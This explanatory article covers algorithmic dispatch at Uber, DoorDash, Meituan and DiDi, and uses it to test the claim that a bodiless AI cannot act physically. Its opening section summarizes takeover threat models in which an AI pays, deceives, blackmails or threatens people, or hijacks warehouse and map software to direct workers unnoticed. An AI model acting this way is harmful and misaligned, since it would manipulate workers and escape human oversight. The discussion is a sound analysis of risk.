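# Dispatch Software That Directs Physical Work: Ride-Hailing, Delivery and Warehouses

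## Software that assigns physical work, and the claim that AI cannot act physically

Algorithmic dispatch is the use of software to choose which person gets a physical task, and when. Uber and other ride-hailing companies use it to send drivers to passengers, and DoorDash uses it to send couriers to restaurants. In Amazon's warehouses, related software determines which item a worker handles next and how long that should take. Uber reports that its drivers and couriers complete more than ten billion trips a year, and DoorDash reports that its couriers deliver more than two billion orders a year. Millions of people a year work through each app. Amazon employs more than 1.5 million people, most of them in warehouses and delivery.

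Dispatch is one part of algorithmic management, the wider use of software to assign, time, monitor, pay, rate or dismiss workers. Both are relevant to the claim, made by some writers, that an AI system could do little physical harm because it has no body. Dispatch software has no body either, yet people drive, carry and pack all day on its instructions. This refutes one version of the claim, but it only begins to answer informed critics, who already accept that software can get people to do things. They doubt that people would go along with a hostile system for long, or in large enough numbers.

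### How a request becomes a physical act

The company that runs a dispatch program must give it an objective function and a set of constraints. The objective function is the quantity that the program minimizes or maximizes, such as the total time that customers spend waiting. The constraints are limits that the program may not cross, or rules that people impose on it. A program that minimizes total waiting time will leave one customer on the kerb for half an hour if that saves the other customers more than half an hour between them. A company that dislikes this result can add a constraint that nobody waits longer than fifteen minutes, and accept a somewhat longer total wait.

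In a traditional taxi office, a human dispatcher assigns the jobs. She answers the telephone, hears the caller's voice, and offers the job by radio to drivers she knows by name. She handles one call at a time, remembers roughly where the cars are, and favours some drivers. But if a caller wants forty cabs at one address at four in the morning, she will probably ask why, and a driver who thinks a job is a bad idea can tell her so. A program can place thousands of jobs in the time she needs for one, and it applies the same rule to all of them. It works only from what the system records, though, so an odd request gets through unless someone has already written a check for it.

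A command channel is the whole path from a request to a physical act. It has six steps, and delivering an ordinary parcel involves all of them. Suppose a customer orders a kettle from an online shop that uses self-employed drivers.

1. Task entry. The customer types in an address and pays. The shop's system creates a record with a destination, a weight and a delivery date, and checks that the payment went through. It has no field for the customer's reasons.
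2. Choice of worker. A program groups the kettle with other parcels for the same streets and gives the group to a driver who is free that morning and has room in the van.
3. Instruction. The driver's phone displays the stops in order, with a map and a time for each.
4. Check of completion. At the door the driver scans the label and photographs the box on the step. The program compares the phone's location with the address.
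5. Payment. The stop goes into the driver's earnings for the day.
6. Penalty. If the scan is missing, or the customer reports that nothing came, the failure goes on the driver's record. Enough failures can bring fewer offers of work, or deactivation, which is the platform's removal of a worker's access to tasks.

On a normal day, no manager looks at this kettle. People at the company wrote the rules for every step in advance, and a person carries the box, but software can make all the choices in between.

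The last three steps account for much of a dispatch system's ability to get physical work done. Someone who messages a stranger to ask for a favour can't easily confirm that the stranger did it, and has no wage to offer or sanction to apply. A dispatch system has all of this in place before the request arrives, and whoever can enter a task at the first step can use it.

### Two forms of the objection

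The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a well-known statement of the objection in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes how an AI far more intelligent than any human might take over the world. Cegłowski said such an AI would begin as a program on a computer, unable to act for itself, and "would have to talk to people" to get anything done. He compared it to the physicist Stephen Hawking with a cat that won't go into its carrier. Hawking could know everything about cats and still not be able to talk this one into the box. Cegłowski argued that having a body would not guarantee success either, because he thought the same cat could resist Einstein, whom he described as burly. He also gave the example of the Australian soldiers who went after emus in the 1930s with machine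 guns mounted on trucks, and gave up after the emus scattered.

Two different claims can hide in remarks like these. The weak form holds that software cannot cause physical acts at all. The strong form holds that software cannot cause enough of them, for long enough, against human opposition. (The names refer to how well each claim stands up. Logically the weak form asserts more, which is why one delivered kettle is enough to contradict it.)

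The weak form of the claim turns up mostly in casual conversation, and the named critics don't hold it. Cegłowski assumed that an AI could talk to people but doubted that they would obey. The economics writer Noah Smith came closer in 2023. As he recounts in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), he reasoned then that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by convincing people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching somebody how to do it. That is still a claim about how much talk can achieve. Even Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety organization and want to stress how new robots would be, write that today's digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands", so they accept that it can act physically by way of people.

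Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, argues the strong form in more detail than anyone else here. In an essay on AI takeover for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he granted that intelligence helps a would-be conqueror but pointed out that conquest also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. "A rogue AI would start out without control of any of these physical resources," he wrote. In the discussion below the essay he made the case concrete. Give the AI a trillion dollars and digital labour equal to a million workers, and let it try to build an army:

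- A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and learn what the factory is for.
- The workers will work out what they are building, and some of them will report it to the government.
- A deserted island has no port or airport, and the United States would probably notice the shipments.
- Small secret workshops could turn out small arms, but a world war takes heavy equipment, which is hard to make in secret.

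Lee does not deny that an AI could hire people, but argues that those people could see what was happening, and that a project of this size would give them and their governments plenty of time to react.

He also doubts that an AI would be good at recruiting. In the comments on another Understanding AI essay, a reply that is apparently his argues that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. The argument is plausible for persuasion, but it applies less to paid work, because a courier doesn't need to feel close to the app.

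The computer scientist Ernest Davis also objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*. In Scientific American in May 2025, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, listed four things that his team thought an AI would need to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch or chemical manufacturing, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without humans once society began to collapse. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these abilities would fail.

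Obedience came up most directly in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. They discussed "self-sufficient" AI, meaning AI with enough robots, mines and factories to keep growing after every human has died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. She then asked him about an easier milestone, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled work at an AI's direction. Lee agreed that this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, if the people were willing. He thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than Cotra's thousand, because the jobs are scattered across the world and a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site. He also doubted that people would be willing,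 saying, "I don't think the humans in that scenario would put up with that."

He may be right about a society that an AI runs entirely. But the earpiece is more like a courier's phone than he acknowledges, and one can look up how far people put up with the phone.

### The reply: pay, persuade or deceive

Writers who worry about AI takeover have a standard answer to the claim that AI cannot act physically, which is that it could get people to act for it. Bostrom's version relies on what he calls cognitive superpowers. The AI he describes can manipulate human psychology, break into software across the world, and quickly make a fortune for itself or its human allies.

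Holden Karnofsky, who summarizes that list in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argues that the danger doesn't require superpowers. He assumes an AI about as capable as a human who works remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, operate robots from a distance, and recruit people through deception, threats or honest offers of a better deal later. Their human allies could rent servers and buy property, and because humans would officially own the property, the authorities would struggle to see what was going on. For readers who can't take a bodiless enemy seriously, he compares the AIs to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilization and can act only through the internet, and he thinks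 we should worry about such people.

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them, or just ask. They cite crime bosses who ran their businesses from prison, as well as cases involving AI. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. These cases refute the weak form of the claim that AI cannot act physically, but they do little against the strong form, because the crowd came once, for fun, and nobody was trying to stop it.

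In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls AIs' lack of physical bodies the best possible counterargument to the idea that a large population of brilliant AIs could take over. He answers that the AIs could use existing machines such as self-driving cars, and that much of what people do is already on behalf of others they have never met. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* adds that people already operate factories and direct air traffic remotely, and that a general AI with suitable equipment could do the same.

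The two camps disagree partly because they imagine different plans. Lee assumes the AI would need an army, and therefore a workforce that could see what it was making, while Yudkowsky assumes it would need very few people. In a passage from 2022 that Noahpinion quotes, Yudkowsky's AI orders proteins by email and bribes or persuades one person, who has no idea who the client is, to mix them in a beaker. With Soares, he now describes a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Most of Lee's obstacles would not arise if a plan like that could work, but they matter a great deal if every workable plan needs thousands of workers for years. Smith has moved some way toward the worried side. He still expects AI to need humans as its physical agents for years. But AI can now write software by itself, and he points out that tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines all run on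 software, so an AI that tampered with it would not have to persuade anyone.

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Amodei don't mention Uber or Amazon when they discuss how an AI without a body could act physically, but a commenter on Lee's Understanding AI essay uses Amazon as an example. The commenter writes that a rogue AI controlling an Amazon warehouse could ship any product to any address without the staff noticing, because they only pick and pack items as the machine directs. A hijacked map service, the commenter adds, could send large numbers of drivers into traffic jams or away from polling places. The AI would need no loyal followers, since it could "subvert the systems that millions of humans already trust and take direction from". Someone, apparently Lee, replied that these were good examples and asked how an AI would get from traffic jams and swarms of toy drones to taking over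 the world.

The commenter guesses that the staff would notice nothing, but he offers no evidence. His scenario also involves two different kinds of program. The warehouse software assigns tasks that customers have created, and Amazon sets its objective and constraints. The intruder is an autonomous agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal, with little or no human direction between them. Amazon's workers take instructions from the warehouse software every day, and for the scenario to work, they would have to keep doing so after the agent began entering the tasks.

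## Uber: how a ride request becomes an instruction to a driver

An Uber driver can decline one trip after another and go home whenever she likes. This makes ride-hailing a better test of whether people obey software than a warehouse, where a manager would soon step in if a worker ignored the screen all morning. Uber needs a driver to accept each ride within seconds, and much of its software is designed to make that likely.

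### From the request to the offer

When a passenger requests a ride, her app sends Uber the pickup point, the destination and the kind of car she wants. Drivers' phones have already been reporting their positions, so Uber's software has a list of nearby cars. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, it then narrows the list based on driver availability, vehicle type, local conditions and special rules such as airport queues.

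Location matters most in choosing a driver, and Uber measures it by how long the driver would take to reach the rider. A car 300 metres away on the wrong side of a river may take longer to arrive than one a kilometre up the road. The program therefore uses AI to predict each candidate driver's arrival time from the street layout and the traffic.

The dispatch program uses the position of a driver's phone, which can differ from the driver's own. Castro, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms*, cite press reports that Amazon delivery drivers hung their phones in trees beside delivery stations to appear closer to the next job. Uber and Lyft had a similar problem at airports, where matching by distance gave drivers a reason to crowd around the terminal. Many ride-hailing companies now use a virtual queue at airports instead, and drivers wait their turn in a designated area.

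When the program has picked a driver, her phone displays the offer and starts a countdown, which in 2021 was 15 seconds at both Uber and Lyft. If she declines or lets the time run out, the request goes to another driver. If she accepts, the phone directs her to the pickup and then to the destination. Afterwards the passenger can rate her, and Uber credits her pay. These steps generate many records. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with British drivers who had used data protection law to obtain their own records from Uber. Each reply typically came as 40 to 45 separate files.

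### Choosing drivers for many riders at once

In its early days Uber gave each rider the closest free car as soon as the request came in. It now uses batched matching, which means collecting requests for a few seconds and pairing them all with drivers at once. A small invented example shows why the delay can be worth it. Two drivers are free, two people want a ride, and the predicted pickup times are as follows:

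| | Rider A | Rider B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Driver 2 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

Rider A asks first. Under the old rule A gets driver 1, who is 2 minutes away. That leaves driver 2 for rider B, who waits 9 minutes, for a total of 11. If the program holds A's request for a few seconds until B's arrives, it can send driver 2 to A and driver 1 to B. The waits are then 3 minutes and 2 minutes, a total of 5. A loses a minute and B saves seven. (Uber's own illustration also starts from waits of 2 and 9 minutes, but ends with two of 4 minutes each, for a total of 8.)

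Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let $t_{ij}$ be the predicted number of minutes for driver $i$ to reach rider $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the program sends driver $i$ to rider $j$ and 0 if it does not. The program looks for the values of $x_{ij}$ that give

$$\min \sum_{i}\sum_{j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{i} x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every rider } j, \qquad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every driver } i, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

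The top line is the objective function, the total wait. The constraints below it require that every rider gets exactly one driver and no driver gets more than one rider. With two drivers and two riders, there are only two complete pairings, which are easy to compare by hand. With ten of each, there are more than 3.6 million, but standard methods find the best one without trying them all. When riders outnumber drivers, no pairing can satisfy the first constraint, so the company has to choose a rule for who waits. Uber says it aims to shorten the average wait, but its public description doesn't include the full formula.

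The formula also counts each match as a trip, even though driver 2 still has to agree to pick up A. If driver 1 accepts B and driver 2 declines A, then A has no car and would have done better under the old rule. The gain from matching this way therefore depends on how often drivers accept requests.

A batch covers only a few seconds, and the best match for those seconds may leave a driver in a suburb where nobody needs a ride home. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, dealt with this by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates from the results of earlier decisions. Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms*, describe how DiDi used past trips to estimate $V$, the earnings that a driver can expect from being in a given place at a given time. In simplified form, each possible match then gets the score

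$$\text{fare} + \gamma\,V(\text{drop-off place and time}) - V(\text{present place and time}),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later earnings less weight. The program solves the same assignment problem as before, except that it makes the total score as large as possible. In trials in several cities, DiDi's engineers reported gains of 0.5 to 5 percent in the value of trips and in the share of requests completed. Lyft introduced a version in 2021 that keeps updating its estimates in real time. Its engineers, Azagirre and colleagues, reported in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* that it served millions of additional riders a year and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

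The percentages are modest, even though both companies were testing their own products. Some of the drivers who met with Binns and colleagues thought that cars now arrive quickly because more drivers are sitting around waiting, and that customers mistakenly credit AI.

### Steering drivers who are free to refuse

In the United States, Uber classes its drivers as independent contractors, and their freedom to decline work helps support that status. California's Proposition 22, a ballot measure that voters passed in November 2020, bars companies from requiring drivers to accept any particular request as a condition of keeping access to the app. British drivers have had the stronger legal status of "workers" since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, but Uber still pays them nothing for the time between trips. In both countries, Uber directs drivers more by changing what a trip is worth to them and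 what they can find out about it than by giving orders.

Uber can move cars across a city without instructing drivers to go, and surge pricing is its best-known method. When requests exceed the available cars in an area, the fare rises, some riders give up, and some drivers head there for the money. Castro and colleagues cite several studies in which surge prices led more drivers to work at busy times and drew them toward busy areas.

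Bonuses influence drivers over a longer period. A driver who has completed 45 trips and gets a bonus at 50 will think harder about declining the next request. Gridwise (2026), which analyses gig workers' earnings data, put the average American ride-hailing driver's bonuses at $317.65 for the last quarter of 2025, about a third more than a year earlier and the highest in more than three years.

Upfront fares give Uber finer control over drivers' pay because the program sets a price for each trip, which the driver sees before accepting. Previously, drivers earned a published rate per minute and per mile, minus a fixed commission. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), an Uber spokesman said the algorithm considers, among other things, a base fare, how far and how long the driver will probably have to drive, how many people currently want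 rides where the trip ends, and any surge, but he did not explain how it combines them. Uber tells drivers in Romania that its own fee will usually be lower when a pickup takes longer than normal, and higher in areas with many drivers and few requests. A driver can therefore earn different amounts for the same journey, depending on how hard it would be for Uber to find another driver.

Matching and pricing can also work together. In *Dynamic Pricing and Matching in Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Korolko, Woodard and colleagues studied a scheme that varies how long riders wait and how far they walk before the program sends a car. They modelled it on Express Pool, an Uber carpooling product. Using Uber data, they found that adjusting prices and waits together could reduce price swings and increase the number of completed trips.

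Uber also controls what drivers know about a trip. If the app hides the destination until pickup, drivers can't pick out the lucrative trips as easily. Experienced drivers responded by calling riders to ask where they were going. Showing the destination makes these calls unnecessary, but it also makes it easier for drivers to refuse trips.

The harshest tool is deactivation, which has led to court cases in the Netherlands when software made the decision. Proposition 22 bars deactivating drivers for declining a particular trip, but drivers worry about milder penalties they can't see. One told Binns and colleagues that when the offers dry up, a driver wonders, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" He said this fear indirectly forces drivers to accept the next trip whether it suits them or not. The study does not establish whether Uber's software penalizes refusals in this way, but the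 worry could have the same effect even if it doesn't.

### What the pay algorithm did to earnings

Uber introduced trip-by-trip pricing, which it called dynamic pricing, in London in February 2023 and had extended it across the UK by that summer. Binns and colleagues compared drivers' pay before and after the change, using data on more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers shared their data through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

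A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Uber counts the time spent driving to a pickup and carrying the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and ready for work. Between 2020 and 2024 the drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's method and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance. Between the year before dynamic pricing and the year after, pay adjusted for inflation fell from £22.20 to £19.06 an hour by the tribunal's method, but only from £37.01 to £35.91 by Uber's. Most of the loss, then, came from longer waits between jobs. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for the next trip than carrying passengers.

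Uber's share of the fare, known as the take rate, had been 25 percent on every trip. The average stayed at 25 percent after the change, but the median rose to 29. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of the fare on expensive trips (University of Oxford, 2025). The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70.

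The researchers also tested whether drivers could still guess what a trip would pay. They trained a statistical model on more than 60 details of each trip from one year, then used it to predict pay in the next. They scored it by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction and below zero when the model does worse than guessing the average. The model scored 0.84 when it predicted 2022 from 2021, −54 when it predicted 2023 from 2022, and 0.89 when it predicted 2024 from 2023. Drivers' years of experience with the old system had presumably become a poor guide to pay in 2023 too, but the 2024 score shows that the new prices followed patterns, which drivers might learn in time.

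The 258 drivers may not represent the population of about 100,000 they came from, because people who already had complaints about Uber may have been more likely to sign up. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed during the period, and the researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay. When the press earlier reported that Uber was taking cuts as high as 47 percent, a company spokesman answered that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had been stable for years. The unchanged average supports his claim, although one driver got half of a £64 fare.

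American estimates of Uber's take rate vary more widely. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 30 percent in trip data that drivers shared from January 2017 to August 2024. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Take Rates* (2025), from the advocacy group NELP, cites 42 percent, up from 32 percent before upfront pricing. In 2026 Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. He found that the gap between what riders paid and what drivers got began to widen in 2019 and grew sharply after upfront pricing arrived in 2022, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Keeping More Than Half the Fare in Some Cities*. Even with that many trips, three drivers are too few to represent the whole country.

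Uber disputes Sherman's numbers. According to The Rideshare Guy, the company says it kept an average of 21 percent of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. The two sides probably disagree partly about what to count, because Uber lists commercial insurance and government fees separately from its service fee. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) puts insurance and operating expenses at nearly 20 percent of the price of a ride. Adding that to Uber's 21 percent gives about 40 percent, close to the figure its critics use. This sum is only a rough guide because it combines different samples, but the two sides may disagree less about the numbers than they appear to.

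Gridwise has the broadest recent data, drawn from more than a billion ride-hailing and delivery tasks. It found that American ride-hailing prices rose 9.6 percent and platform fees per trip rose 33.2 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, while drivers' gross pay per trip rose 3.6 percent. Shibu (2026), in *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year*, reports Uber's objection that the data cover "a very small fraction" of workers. Uber had also written in January that its share of fares was roughly flat and had recently fallen slightly.

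Some critics suspect that the program tests how little each driver will accept. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that dynamic pay does this continually. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, described something fairly close to this on a call with investors in February 2024, when he spoke of targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and "behavioral patterns", with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". *We Investigated Uber Again*, by Gardner and Quigley of the advocacy newsroom More Perfect Union, describes a 2024 test in which seven drivers saw different pay for the same rides. Uber rejected the result. Seven drivers are too few to settle the matter, and the Oxford data show that pay varied but not whether the program was testing what drivers would accept.

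Many drivers seem to have kept working as the terms got worse. Binns and colleagues had continuous records for 114 drivers from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards but were still driving for Uber. The group excludes drivers who quit, so nobody can tell from it how many drivers put up with the change.

### How often drivers say no

Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied Uber drivers for nine months and published their results in 2016 as *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. They concluded that Uber controlled its drivers indirectly, by having information that the drivers lacked and by presenting the company's choices as the workings of technology. Drivers at that time accepted requests without seeing the destination. They also risked losing access to the app if their acceptance rate fell below a level such as 80 or 90 percent,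 so a high rate is poor evidence that they trusted the software.

Uber later tried something close to the reverse in California. At the start of 2020, it began showing drivers there the trip time, distance, destination and fare before they accepted, according to Uber's *Keeping you in the driver's seat*. The company also let them set their own prices as a multiple of the standard fare. More than a year later, it told the San Francisco Chronicle that a third of its California drivers were refusing more than 80 percent of their requests, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Even if the other drivers had accepted every trip, the average driver would have refused more than a quarter of requests.

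That is far from unquestioning obedience, but Uber released the figure while it was considering removing these options, and it had an interest in making the refusals look bad. It also did not publish an acceptance rate for all drivers. The effects on passengers are harder to measure. Hiltzik (2021), in *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers*, quotes the company as saying that pickup times in California had increased by 56 percent and that the options had led drivers to refuse more trips. But the pandemic was also disrupting the supply of drivers and the demand for rides. Uber reported in *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) that cancellations by riders had risen 117 percent in a year. It blamed fares that drivers had set above the standard rate and the lack of an upfront price for riders, so the 117 percent doesn't measure drivers' refusals.

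Uber responded by removing drivers' power to set fares from the app in 2021. Proposition 22 had passed a few months earlier with many drivers' support, and some of them told Hiltzik that they felt deceived. A company can limit the choices of workers it considers too selective, at least where the law allows it.

Castro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, studied the virtual queues at airports, in which the driver who has waited longest gets the next offer. From Chicago's O'Hare, a short trip to a nearby area paid an average of $10 to $20, while a long one could pay about $60. A driver at the head of the queue who declines a short trip will see another offer within seconds, so if she has already waited two hours, it makes sense for her to hold out for the $60. The drivers behind her have the same reason to decline. Each refusal takes about 10 seconds, so after 12 refusals the rider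 has waited two minutes and has quite likely cancelled. A driver further back may have been glad to take the trip but never received the offer.

The researchers modeled these refusals rather than counting them. In the model, drivers try to earn as much as possible, know their place in the queue and see every destination. The fares and destinations came from a public record of 4.53 million trips that began at O'Hare between November 2018 and March 2020. During those months, real drivers in Chicago did not see destinations in advance, and Uber and Lyft could send a driver to the back of the queue for declining, often after several refusals. The study therefore shows what well-informed drivers would have reason to do if they lost almost nothing by refusing.

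In the simulations of strict first-come-first-served dispatch, adding drivers to the queue beyond a certain point barely increased the number of completed trips, because drivers near the front kept declining low-fare requests until they expired. Finding work for every driver who arrived would have required riders to wait through more than 100 refusals, or over 15 minutes. Offering low-fare trips to drivers at the back would solve this, since they would accept a small fare to skip the rest of the wait. But drivers who had waited longest would then have lower priority for some destinations, which they would consider unfair.

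The paper proposes dividing the queue into groups. The program offers each trip to a random driver in the first group and, if she declines, to a random driver in the next. A cheap trip then moves back through the queue in a few large jumps and soon reaches someone who wants it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this completes as many trips as any method could, and that moving drivers to the back of the queue for declining would not improve on it.

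Under this scheme, the program spends less time on drivers who will refuse, without making any driver more obedient. Something similar happens in the rest of the city, where a refused request passes to another driver and the rider usually just waits longer. One driver's refusal does little to stop a bad request if a willing driver is a few minutes away. Refusals stop a trip only when nearly everyone who gets the offer turns it down before the rider gives up.

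The refusals in California and in the airport model also concerned money and time. In 2020, a California driver could see a trip's destination and pay but not the reason for it, and fraudsters have used that gap to make drivers unwitting couriers. None of these studies measured how often drivers turn down a well-paid trip because something about it seems wrong.

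## DoorDash and Meituan: how food orders are assigned to couriers

A food order is harder to dispatch than a ride. A passenger is usually ready when she requests the car, but a restaurant still has to cook the meal. Couriers who arrive early have to wait, and the food gets cold if they arrive late. A courier can also carry several orders at once, so the software has to group orders as well as assign them to couriers.

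DoorDash assigns orders to couriers with an engine called DeepRed. *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meituan, which has the largest share of the Chinese market, has more than five million couriers and delivers more than 60 million orders a day. Engineers at both companies have published fairly detailed accounts of their systems that show where people set the rules and where the software decides.

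### How DeepRed chooses a courier

*Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash's Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) follows a single order through DeepRed. The program first lists the offers it could make. It looks for nearby couriers who are free and couriers about to finish a delivery who could take the order next. It also looks for other orders from the same restaurant or block, or going to a nearby address, and adds offers that combine them with this one.

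Models trained on past deliveries then predict how each possible offer would turn out. One predicts when the food will be ready. Others predict how long each part of the courier's trip will take, including driving, parking, collecting the food and getting back to the vehicle. Some of these are very simple. For example, DoorDash can estimate parking time at a particular store by using the average from the past month. Another model predicts whether the courier will accept the offer. DoorDash expects more refusals than usual on a rainy evening in a city where many couriers ride motorbikes.

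The program uses these predictions to score each offer, balancing the courier's time against the customer's wait. Prediction errors add up on longer routes, so the score penalizes complicated ones. A mixed-integer program, a form of optimization in which some of the choices are yes or no, then picks the set of offers with the best total score. It can also hold an order back if a better-placed courier will soon be free or the kitchen needs more time. The courier can decline the offer when it appears on her phone, and the program then has to find someone else.

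### Why DoorDash stopped matching one order to one courier

DoorDash's earlier system added one delivery at a time to a courier's route. Each round of dispatch was therefore the same assignment problem that Uber solves with batched matching, and DoorDash solved it with the standard Hungarian algorithm. Jin (2020) explains in *Next-Generation Optimization for Dasher Dispatch at DoorDash* that DoorDash replaced the algorithm because it was too slow on large cases for a system that runs several times a minute and could not handle routes with two or more deliveries.

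A faster computer would not have solved the second problem. The Hungarian algorithm uses a table with one cost for each pairing of a courier and an order. Two orders from the same restaurant take a courier much less than twice as long as one, but separate costs for each order can't represent this, so the program needs a cost for the two orders together.

DoorDash describes its new formulation only in outline, but a simplified version looks like this. Let $S$ be a group of one or more orders, let $c_{iS}$ be the cost of giving that group to courier $i$, and let $x_{iS}$ be 1 if the program makes that offer and 0 if it does not. The program looks for

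$$\min \sum_i\sum_S c_{iS}\,x_{iS}$$

subject to

$$\sum_i\sum_{S\ni j}x_{iS}=1\ \text{ for every order } j,\qquad \sum_S x_{iS}\le 1\ \text{ for every courier } i,\qquad x_{iS}\in\{0,1\}.$$

The first constraint puts every order in exactly one of the chosen groups, and the second gives each courier at most one group. To let an order wait for the next round, the company can relax the first constraint and add a penalty for waiting. Allowing groups makes the problem much larger. Twenty orders make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and each of them could go to any courier nearby. The program therefore considers only promising combinations, and DoorDash pays for a fast commercial solver called Gurobi to handle them. Jin reports that solvers of this kind were up to ten times faster than the Hungarian algorithm even on the old one-to-one problem.

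To avoid risking live deliveries on an untested program, DoorDash ran the old and new programs on the same orders, used only the old one's answers, and logged the differences. The answers matched more than 99 percent of the time, and the rest were ties between equally good solutions. This showed that the new program could do the old one's job, but any gain from combining orders had to come later.

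### When to combine two orders

Suppose two couriers would need a total of 42 minutes to deliver two orders separately. One courier could deliver both in 28 minutes, but the second customer would get her food 6 minutes late. Whether the program should combine the orders depends on how bad that delay is compared with the benefit of saving 14 minutes of courier time.

Let $w$ be the cost of one late minute, measured in minutes of courier time. The separate deliveries cost 42 and the combined delivery costs $28+6w$, so the program combines the orders when

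$$28+6w<42,\qquad\text{that is, when } w<\tfrac{14}{6}\approx 2.3.$$

If $w$ is 1, the combined trip costs 34 and the program combines the orders. If $w$ is 3, the combined trip costs 46 and the program keeps the orders separate, even though the restaurants, streets and couriers are the same. A penalty for complicated routes also affects the decision. If the company adds 5 to the cost of the combined trip, the program combines the orders only when $w$ is below 1.5.

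A person chose $w$. The program can predict that the second customer's food will be 6 minutes late, but it can't determine how much weight that delay should have relative to the courier's time. DoorDash's staff make this choice somewhat less directly than in the example, because the company also uses software to tune its scoring parameters, but they still decide what the tuning should improve. According to a DoorDash job posting, the company's logistics organization has more than 100 engineers, and their systems "guide millions of Dashers", as DoorDash calls its couriers.

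*Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization* (Feng, Liao and Xie, 2026) describes a later DoorDash system that sets peak pay and the batch rate together for each area and period of the day. Peak pay is the extra money DoorDash offers couriers at busy times, and the batch rate is the percentage of deliveries that share a courier's trip with another delivery.

Two separate systems once made these decisions, and they could work against each other. On a Friday evening in San Francisco, for example, the assignment system might combine many orders to save money because there were plenty of couriers. This would slow deliveries, and the other system might respond by paying for even more couriers, which could cost more than combining the orders had saved.

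An invented example shows what changes when one program makes both choices. Each cell gives the average delivery time and the cost per delivery:

| | Few combined orders | Many combined orders |
|---|---|---|
| No peak pay | 36 minutes, $7.00 | 40 minutes, $6.20 |
| Peak pay of $2 | 31 minutes, $8.60 | 34 minutes, $7.40 |

With a budget of $7.50 per delivery, the company can deliver fastest by offering peak pay and combining many orders, and deliveries take 34 minutes. If it cuts the budget to $7.20, the best choice is to do neither, and deliveries take 36 minutes.

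The real program makes this choice for nearly half a million combinations of place and time under one shared budget. Write $n_{st}$ for the number of deliveries in place $s$ at time $t$, $D_{stij}$ for their average duration at peak-pay level $i$ and batch-rate level $j$, $C_{stij}$ for the total cost, and $B$ for the budget. The program then solves

$$\min \sum_{s,t,i,j} n_{st}\,D_{stij}\,x_{stij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,t,i,j} C_{stij}\,x_{stij}\le B,$$

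with exactly one peak-pay level and one batch-rate level for each place and time. There is no $w$ in this formula, but the budget does a similar job. By allowing $7.50 in the small example instead of $7.20, the company in effect agrees to pay 40 cents more per delivery to save two minutes.

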